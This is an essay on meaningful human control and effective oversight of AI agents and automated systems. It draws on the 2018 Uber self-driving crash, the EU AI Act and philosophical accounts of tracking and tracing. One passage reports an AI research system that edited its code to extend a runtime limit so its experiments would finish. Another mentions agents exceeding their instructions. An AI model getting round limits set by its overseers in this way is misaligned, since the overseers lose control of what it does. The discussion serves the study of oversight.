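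Someone also has to decide which actions are risky enough to refer, and reasonable reviewers may disagree. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. These reviewers were simulated, but an office worker and her manager could easily differ as much about old drafts.

The office worker could ask the agent to consult her only about files that look like signed documents. She might then get five requests a day and read every one. But if a colleague had saved the signed contract under the name of an early draft, the agent might delete it without asking.

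## What makes control meaningful when nobody is watching?

An agent that asks the office worker about only five files a day decides the rest by itself, so whether she controls what happens to the folder depends partly on how the agent behaves when she isn't looking. Philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology think people can be in control even then, as long as the machine responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. Other researchers start with the person who oversees the machine and work out what she has to know and be able to do.

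### A phrase from the debate on weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. The idea spread quickly, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Part of its appeal was that it required more than "a human in the loop", since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop. But nobody had worked out in detail what made control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that this left lawmakers and engineers unable to tell which rules or designs the principle required.

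Some people in the debate held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought that commanders could keep control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even if nobody took part at the moment of attack. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three policies from the same literature. A person can confine the weapon within set limits, control every critical event, or monitor the weapon at all times and intervene when necessary. For the office worker, these would mean restricting the agent to one subfolder, deciding on every deletion herself, or watching the list all night.

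### Reasons and ownership

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for an answer in the philosophy of moral responsibility. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which is about people acting without machines. Fischer and Ravizza hold that someone is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process leading to the action, which they call a mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own. Frankfurt uses "guidance" differently, since his coasting driver guides the car because he is ready to step in.

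A mechanism responds to reasons if a person acting on it would recognise strong reasons for acting differently and, in a broad enough range of circumstances, act on them. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows he ought to go out, but his fear keeps him indoors, and would do so in almost any circumstances. He therefore lacks guidance control over staying in. The person doesn't have to be able to bring about the circumstances imagined in this test, because they only show what the actual mechanism is like, much as we can know that a glass is fragile without dropping it.

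A mechanism is the person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew she was relying on chance. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite flexibly, but the mechanism she acts on isn't her own.

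### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines. When the office worker clears the folder through an agent, the mechanism consists of her, the agent, and the people and rules that connect them. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, and ownership into one called tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. A system can therefore give the right answers and still fail to track the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without mistakes, but only because most of the wolves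 in its photographs were standing in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The office worker's agent could succeed in the same way. Suppose it deletes every file that nobody has opened for two years, and this year all of those happen to be unwanted drafts. It deletes the right files without tracking her reasons, because it would also have deleted a contract that nobody had opened in that time. To track her reasons, it would have to keep a signed contract whatever the file's name, and delete a draft from a finished project unless she came to have a reason to keep it.

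A system can also track a person's goal without tracking her reasons for limiting how it is pursued. Passi and Singh describe a test in which the company Sakana AI used a system to automate scientific research and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to finish them by editing the code to extend the limit instead of making them faster.

Tracing builds on a familiar idea about blame. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely by the time he crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. With a machine, someone else may have made the earlier choice. Tracing therefore requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognize that people may legitimately hold her to account for those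 effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such a person to be in place before anything goes wrong, because she will be able to prevent harm and will have a motive to do so.

This also creates duties for people who are about to rely on a machine. A pilot should check beforehand whether a collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to in an emergency. He can't inspect everything himself, so the designers have to make this check feasible.

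### Absent but in control, present but not

Two of the military cases show that who operates a weapon matters little to whether it is under meaningful human control. In one, a commander knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a controlled attack, though an unlawful one, because the weapon does what the commander has reason to want and he knows what he is doing. In the other, the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to the commanders, who accept responsibility for them but overestimate the weapon. No one understands both the weapon's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though a commander decides to launch it.

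The same contrast can arise with the folder. Suppose the company's records manager has tested the agent on copies of old folders that included contracts with misleading names. She knows which kinds of files it gets wrong and has barred it from touching them, and she accepts that her colleagues will come to her if anything goes missing. If the agent works as well as it did in the tests, the folder is under meaningful human control even while everyone is asleep.

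Now suppose the office worker approves each deletion. She accepts that this is her job, but she believes the agent has read every file, and nothing on the screen shows that it has only looked at dates. The developer knows it checks only dates, but expects users to check the contents. She can stop any deletion, yet the folder isn't under meaningful human control, because the agent's choices don't track her reasons, her approvals add nothing to those choices, and nobody both understands the agent and expects to answer for it.

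### A car that overrules its driver

International road traffic conventions from 1949 and 1968 treat control as one operator's ability to steer a vehicle directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people and institutions should ultimately stay in control, "though not necessarily directly". Many people's reasons are then relevant to what a car does, so there must be some way to order them.

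Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they influence the machine's behaviour. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to what the machine does, while distant reasons explain why it should do it. This table adds the folder examples to theirs.

| Distance | Car | Shared folder | Who typically has the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Brake now | Delete this file | The driver or user |
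| Further | Get home safely | Make space without losing anything the team needs | The driver or user, with her wider plans |
| Distant | Obey traffic law | Keep contracts for as long as the law requires | Legislators and society |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to cars that can either drive themselves or let a person drive. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, with its "autopilot" on, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car did respond to his near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond well enough to that. Besides failing to recognise the lorry, it hadn't acted on earlier signs that he wasn't ready to take over. It could, for example, have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more human control. Better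 automation could have given the driver more control by making the car respond to what he wanted overall.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, as an example of a rule for conflicting reasons, that the car should disregard any near reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then act on the nearest reason that remains. They illustrate this with two invented drivers. Lucy insists on driving herself through thick fog, and her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because driving straight on would have defeated her plan to get home safely. John sees the same accident from a self-driving car and tries to accelerate past. His car takes over, pulls in and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue people is more distant than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't advocate cars that enforce this particular duty, and they accept that a different rule could leave drivers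 more freedom.

But distance seems a poor guide to which reason should take priority. Suppose Lucy had swerved to avoid a child the sensors had missed. A car that wrongly judged the swerve to be dangerous would have overridden her for her own safety. Similarly, the office worker telling the agent to stop is about as near as a reason can be, yet an agent following the rule could carry on because stopping would conflict with her more distant aim of making space. People often say "stop" because a machine has misunderstood their more distant aims, so the machine can't rely on its understanding of those aims to decide whether to obey.

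### Which reasons, and whose?

A deeper problem is that the word "reason" has two meanings. Someone who takes a detour to avoid a traffic jam that cleared an hour ago has what philosophers call a motivating reason, which is whatever moves her to act, but she lacks a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of the action.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists largely of intentions and plans, which suggests motivating reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory seems to need normative ones. A drug addict who can't stop always acts on a powerful motivating reason, his craving. He lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons he has for stopping.

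If tracking concerns motivating reasons, the commander's unlawful attack was under control, because the weapon responded to his reasons for attacking. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the attack was not under control, because the weapon failed to respond to the much stronger reasons against it.

The kind of reason a system tracks also affects whether it can track one that nobody has considered. The office worker never thought about the contracts that evening, so the agent had no thoughts of hers about them to follow. But her team needs the contracts, and that is a normative reason for keeping them whether or not anyone has it in mind. An agent could respond to that reason by recognising what a signed contract is for. It could also respond to the client's message reopening a finished project, although everything the office worker had in mind favoured deleting the drafts.

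The normative reading gives welcome results in those cases. Taken to its limit, though, it implies that an agent tracks perfectly if it always does what there is most reason to do, whatever anybody wants. People might be glad to have such an agent, but it would be odd to say they controlled it. The test of fit avoids this problem because it counts only what the person intends and the limits she would insist on if asked.

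Normative reasons also make it harder to say who is in control. The office worker, the records manager and the developer may all have the same reason to avoid losing a contract. If the agent responds to that reason, that doesn't show that any particular one of them controls it. Tracking can then show that the agent behaves as it should, but only tracing can identify a person who controls it.

### If nobody could have stepped in

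Neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires a stop button. Leaving out that requirement may seem to confuse control with reliability, since a passenger can rely on a well-run train without driving it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues can answer that the people who run the railway control the train, while the passenger controls only where she goes.

Their approach also helps with the coasting driver who doesn't know his brakes have failed. If the car is part of the mechanism, the mechanism wouldn't have responded to a child in the road, so the car wasn't under control even though he never needed to brake. If the car had a reliable system that brakes for children, it could be under control even with the driver's own pedal still broken.

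But people's reasons can change while a machine is working. Suppose the office worker decides at dinner to keep last year's drafts but can't tell the agent. It keeps acting on the reasons she had at five o'clock. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to change its behaviour when the relevant people's reasons change, so an agent nobody can reach stops tracking her reasons as soon as she changes her mind. The ability to intervene, which seemed unnecessary, is therefore part of tracking whenever those reasons might change.

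How quickly a user can reach the machine matters too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that obeys commands from Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes. They rightly point out that the delay doesn't change the order of reasons on their scale, but if the vehicle will reach a crater in ten minutes, a command to steer away will arrive four minutes too late. An agent that runs for a month needs a way for its user to change her instructions, because she will probably learn something in that time that changes what she wants. An agent that clears a folder in ten minutes hardly needs this, provided it archives the files instead of deleting them.

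### Measuring control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat them as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. This makes sense for tracking, because an agent that spares 99 contracts in 100 responds better to the office worker's reasons than one that spares 90, though neither may be good enough if a single contract is very valuable.

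Tracing is harder to measure because it requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. An example with invented numbers shows why it is important to score people separately. Suppose a developer scores 9 out of 10 for understanding the agent and 2 for recognising that she may have to answer for it, while an office worker scores 2 and 9. Their average on each scale is 5.5, which looks tolerable. But because one person needs both kinds of understanding, each person's lower score is the one that matters, and for both of them it is 2. A records manager who scores 6 on each scale would provide much better tracing than the two of them together, though the averages are similar.

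A score of this kind can show where a system is weak, but not how much control is enough. Calvert notes that critics have long complained about the lack of a clear way to apply the concept, and that interpretations of it have tended to diverge.

### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person supervising the machine. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

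- She has causal power, meaning that she can really change what the system does or what effects it has. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- She has epistemic access. She knows enough about the system, the risk and the available remedies to choose the right one, though she needn't know everything.
- She has self-control, so she can decide on a course of action and carry it out.
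- She has fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use her position to make its decisions worse.

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Like tracking, effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how effective an overseer needs to be depends on the situation.

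Research on vigilance bears most directly on the condition of self-control. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective, even if that person is willing. The remedy is then to change the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice from work psychology, suggesting that more motivating and satisfying jobs could also make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions.

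A person who lacks one condition may see the others differently. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are impressions, so they don't show how much the participants knew.

Passi and Singh also list four components of effective oversight, but theirs are specific to AI agents. The user must know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time to correct failures. Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. By control they mean setting limits, such as on which tools or data the agent may use, so a user can exercise some of it before the work starts.

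Passi and Singh argue that builders tend to give users ways to intervene but neglect the knowledge and observation that make intervention useful. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission and they could interrupt it. Even a complete record of what agents do may not help much. In one study Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

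None of Passi and Singh's components corresponds to self-control or fitting intentions. An attentive user and a distracted one could have the same information and controls. Passi and Singh ask organisations to give overseers time, training and authority, which would help with attention, but a user with the wrong intentions could have all three.

### Where the verdicts differ

The two approaches often agree, because tracking applies to the whole system and a person can be part of it. If the office worker reliably catches every contract a careless agent proposes to delete, the system they form tracks her reasons. The table compares tracking and tracing with the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues in other cases.

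| Case | Tracking and tracing | Conditions for an effective overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tested by the records manager permanently deletes the right files while everyone sleeps | Under control | Nobody oversees the night's deletions effectively |
| The office worker approves deletions unread, and nobody understands the agent | Not under control | Ineffective |
| She understands the agent and uses it to destroy evidence of her own fraud | Under control, if motivating reasons count | Ineffective, because her intentions are wrong |
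| She catches every mistake, but she and the developer each believe the other would have to answer for one | Doubtful, because nobody expects to answer for the agent | Effective |

The fraud case shows that tracking and tracing, at least on the motivating reading, don't protect anyone from the person in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. Sterz and colleagues include this protection in their conditions, which therefore suit an organisation that wants overseers to prevent harm.

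The disagreement about the agent that works well overnight matters more to people who delegate. If control requires an effective overseer, the office worker has to stay awake, arrange for someone else to, or make the deletions reversible. If tracking and tracing are enough, she can go to bed, which is much of the point of having an agent. But her control then depends on whether the agent tracks her reasons, and a run of good results can't establish that, as the example of the wolves in the snow shows. Somebody has to find out what it would do with files it hasn't yet processed. The records manager's tests cover contracts with misleading names only because she thought of including them. An overseer might catch a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to test for, if she could stay attentive for long enough.

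## Who answers for an action that nobody watched, and does requiring an overseer help?

When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, it relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch the car's mistakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent most of the previous six seconds looking down.

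### Six seconds in Tempe

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is travelling at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
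| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in its path | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
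| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 miles per hour | Starts to steer away |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed the system to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

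Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. Uber expected the operator to handle such emergencies.

Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported events, but its log showed no use near the time of the crash.

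12News, a local broadcaster, reported that Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly how long she had after looking up. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

### What Uber had removed

The car was a modified Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

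Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. A new tablet made recording easier, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it.

A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators this way who had broken the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

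When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also restored the second operator, and a camera now sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber could evidently have used these safeguards earlier, although it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### Who faced charges

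Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation.

According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona State University law journal, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

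NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) quotes both sides at the hearing. The driver's lawyer argued that a crash was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Both could be right, because one party's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, and if the simulation is right, Volvo's brakes would have too. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But the agency investigates accidents to prevent others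 and does not assign blame.

### Was there a responsibility gap?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame when a learning machine does harm. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that changes its own rules as it works may do things that neither could have predicted. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer cover everything the machines do.

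There is little sign of such a gap in Tempe. People decided that the software would discard an object's history, delay braking and leave emergencies to the operator. They also knew that pedestrians might cross anywhere, since Uber trained its operators to watch for that. Nobody could have predicted the sequence of misclassifications the car would make of Herzberg, but Uber had every reason to expect misclassifications. Similarly, someone who leaves the gate open for a dangerous dog is responsible for doing so, even if they can't predict whom it will bite.

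Matthias could reply that he was concerned with machines that keep learning after release, and that nothing in the NTSB's account suggests this car was doing so. AI agents are a better test, because nobody writes the rule an agent uses to decide whose job to cancel. But developers and many users know that agents sometimes do more than they were asked to. A true responsibility gap would require a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, caused by a machine that was reasonable to release.

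The Tempe crash does suggest a different kind of gap. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone who both understands a system and expects to answer for it. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no manager dedicated solely to the safety of testing on public roads. Each of its decisions had a reason, such as avoiding radar interference or running more cars. But the company seems to have lacked someone whose main job was to notice that these decisions together left one unsupervised person as the only reliable protection against a collision. A company can fill this kind of gap by appointing such a person, even if its machine is unpredictable.

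### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by making the operator take the blame. Her cases include the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

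Passi and Singh extend the idea to people who use AI agents, warning that these users may be "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". Banks, Shaw and Large make a similar point about partly self-driving cars in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*. They complain that investigators often examine each component separately and, if every component worked as designed, attribute the crash to human error.

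The criminal case fits Elish's pattern, because prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, and cleared Uber. But the NTSB investigated Uber's management as thoroughly as it investigated her, and she had more control than the people Elish has in mind, because she could have stopped the car. The vigilance decrement doesn't explain her distraction either, because her phone began streaming the show a few minutes before the car reached a public road.

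The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, said she had already completed the same route 73 times. Her experience may explain why watching a show seemed safe to her, but she still chose to watch it.

The metaphor would fit better if she had been using the tablet as Uber required, or if her mind had wandered after an uneventful hour. An operator in that position could not count on the car to warn her in time. Banks and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that drivers need about seven or eight seconds' notice to take over safely, but Uber's car gave only 0.2 seconds.

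*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Uber's procedures instead required operators to watch the road continuously and act before any alert. Very few people could do this throughout every shift, though nearly anyone could for a few seconds. With 254 operators in Tempe, Uber could be almost certain that some of them would be looking away at any given time. Vasquez was responsible for her behavior that evening, but Uber was also responsible because its policy depended on no operator ever behaving that way.

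### Those who set the terms

In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev (2026) argues that responsibility "attaches to those who delegate and design". Radanliev treats old stories about artificial servants as models of delegation, and asks what authority people gave each servant, how they could stop it, and who was responsible when it failed. The golem of Jewish folklore, for example, protects people but obeys only under certain conditions, so the story includes a way to override it. Radanliev concludes that the main danger is that people give up their responsibility to the things they make.

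These stories can show that the problem is old, but they can't prove that someone is always responsible, a claim Matthias rejects. Radanliev's principle is also of little help in deciding how to treat several parties who each delegated something. For example, Uber delegated driving to the car and supervision to Vasquez, and Arizona left Uber to decide how to test safely.

Uber chose the software, the number of operators and how often to check on them, and it could have changed any of these at little risk to itself. Vasquez could choose only whether to do the job as instructed. This difference supports holding Uber responsible for the conditions that made the crash likely, without excusing her.

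By the same reasoning, Radanliev's principle shouldn't be applied too broadly to the office worker. She delegates to an agent, but she didn't design it, and her employer may have told her to use it. She had no real say in the terms if the company that sold the agent concealed how it chooses files, but she did have a say if the company warned her that the agent reads only dates and she ignored the warning.

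### What Article 14 requires

Legislators often respond to these problems by requiring a human overseer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires one for "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The article doesn't cover an agent that tidies a shared folder, and cars fall mainly under separate rules.

Article 14 is addressed first to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

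- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

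None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

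The clause on automation bias is unusual in naming a psychological weakness, but knowing about the bias may not do much to correct it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second person asked to confirm a match may therefore defer to the machine just as the first did. The clause will do more good if providers treat it as a reason to change the design, for example by having overseers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

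The Tempe crash shows how much depends on how regulators read Article 14. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She could take control at any moment by braking or steering. Had Article 14 applied, Uber might have satisfied most of it if regulators had treated it as a list of abilities, but would have struggled if they had asked it to show that a single person could effectively oversee this car for a whole shift.

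### Green's case against required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms that governments use. He argues that these policies assume abilities people don't have, because people defer to algorithms' mistakes and also overrule their correct recommendations. In experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk made less accurate predictions than the algorithm did alone, and they judged its accuracy poorly. Green also cites research finding that judges in Kentucky were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black.

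This evidence shows that overseers are unreliable. Green argues that requiring one also makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, so having an overseer may not be better than having none. Officials can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and its vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one harmful mistake in every 1,000 decisions. If nobody oversees the machine, it has to meet that standard by itself. If the regulator believes that reviewers catch 90 per cent of mistakes, it can approve a machine that makes ten per 1,000 decisions, expecting one to get through. If reviewers actually catch only 40 per cent, six get through. The reviewers have prevented four mistakes, but the public is still worse off than if the regulator had insisted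 on a better machine.

Something similar happened in Arizona with a private company. From March 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to state in writing that the car met several requirements, including that it could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its driving system failed. A company that kept a person inside didn't have to submit anything. Uber also left emergency responses such as braking to the operator instead of making the car capable of them.

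Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve the agency's case through a democratic process. At present, critics usually have to prove that an algorithm is harmful once an agency has already started using it.

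The NTSB recommended a similar arrangement for Arizona, but with experts taking the public's role. Companies would have to apply before testing and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators. Pennsylvania had already introduced such a process and asked all six of its applicants for more information before granting a permit. But applying there was voluntary, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules like these reduce risk.

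Green's proposal could also delay useful systems. Officials make biased and careless decisions without algorithms, and nobody requires them to prove that their decisions are fair and careful. A fair test would compare the algorithm and its overseer with how officials decide now, not with perfect decisions.

### What a required overseer can still secure

Most of the evidence against overseers concerns people who are watching a machine or receiving its advice. Someone who reviews a decision after a complaint has a different job. She knows which case to look at, and the person affected can give her information the machine didn't have. She can still be biased towards the original decision, but she doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case something goes wrong. European data protection law already gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene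 in them. People can exercise these rights only if the reviewer has the authority to change the result.

Article 14 can also be used against the bad designs that Green fears it will excuse. It requires providers to make effective oversight possible, so evidence that ordinary people can't oversee a system is evidence that the system breaks the law. Read this way, the article shifts some of the burden of proof, as Green wants. But enforcement is weak, because most providers of systems in the listed areas will assess their own compliance. Independent tests with planted errors would make it harder for them to falsely claim that oversight works.

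Establishing what went wrong also requires records. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because Uber had kept detailed data and handed it over. Passi and Singh want organisations that deploy AI agents to guarantee similar access after an incident, with independent review and a clear way to report failures. Without such records, the person closest to the incident may be unable to show that others were also at fault.

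A right to contest a decision helps someone who has lost a benefit or a job interview, because an official can restore either. It could not help Elaine Herzberg, who was killed. If the office worker's agent archives a colleague's contract, the colleague can ask for it back, provided he finds out that it is gone and knows whom to ask.

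## How can a person's intent stay in force without constant watching?

A colleague who gets his contract back from the archive has lost only a little time, but the office worker would still rather the agent had left the contract alone. She also wants to go home in the evening, so she needs a way to hold the agent to her intent that takes little of her attention, and only when she can give it. That can be before the agent starts, while it works, or afterwards.

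### Stating the purpose

Armies had this problem long before computers. A commander can't direct every unit during a battle, and circumstances often change faster than new orders arrive. Many armies therefore give their units a statement of the commander's intent along with their tasks, describing the purpose of the operation and the situation the commander wants at the end. An officer who knows only that he must hold a bridge might keep guarding it while the enemy crosses at a ford downstream. If he also knows that the purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing the river, he can send soldiers to the ford without waiting for new orders.

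The instruction "Clear the old files from the shared folder" states a task but not its purpose. The office worker could add that the team needs space for a new project, that nobody will want the drafts from finished projects, and that the team must always be able to prove what it agreed with a client. The last point covers the signed contracts without mentioning them. It also covers an email in which a client accepted a price, which a rule about contracts would have missed. Every specification leaves out some cases, and a statement of purpose can cover some of them.

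Unlike her, commanders rely on officers who have trained for years in the same methods and will have to answer for what they do. An agent may also interpret a purpose too broadly, and delete a colleague's photographs because the team needs space. So she should state limits as well, such as that the agent must leave alone any file it is unsure about. The evidence for commander's intent comes from experience with people, so it only suggests that the method would work with agents.

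Armies also check that a subordinate has understood an order by having him explain beforehand how he means to carry it out. The office worker can do something similar by reviewing the agent's plan, which takes a few minutes of her full attention before anything has gone wrong. But a plan to "find old files, check them and delete them" leaves out the difficult choices, and agents revise their plans as they work. She would learn more from a list of the 20 files the agent found hardest to classify.

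She could also try her instruction on a copy of the folder. The computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed distinguished two kinds of reliability: whether an agent succeeds when people word the task differently, and whether it succeeds repeatedly with the same wording. If two instructions that mean the same to her lead the agent to delete different files, she should check the files deleted under only one of them, because her wording leaves open what happens to them.

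Sorting a few files by hand first would also help, because some limits come to mind only during the work. Suppose 20 of the folder's 1,000 files are signed contracts. If she sorts 50 files chosen at random, she has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one contract, and one is enough to remind her.

All these methods depend on the agent understanding her. Passi and Singh distinguish guidance, which gives an agent directions, from configuration, which limits what it can do, such as which directories it can open. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete a contract, however badly it misreads her purpose. The restriction needs no attention once set, but it covers only what software can check, such as whether a file is in a particular subfolder, and not whether it is "anything we might need".

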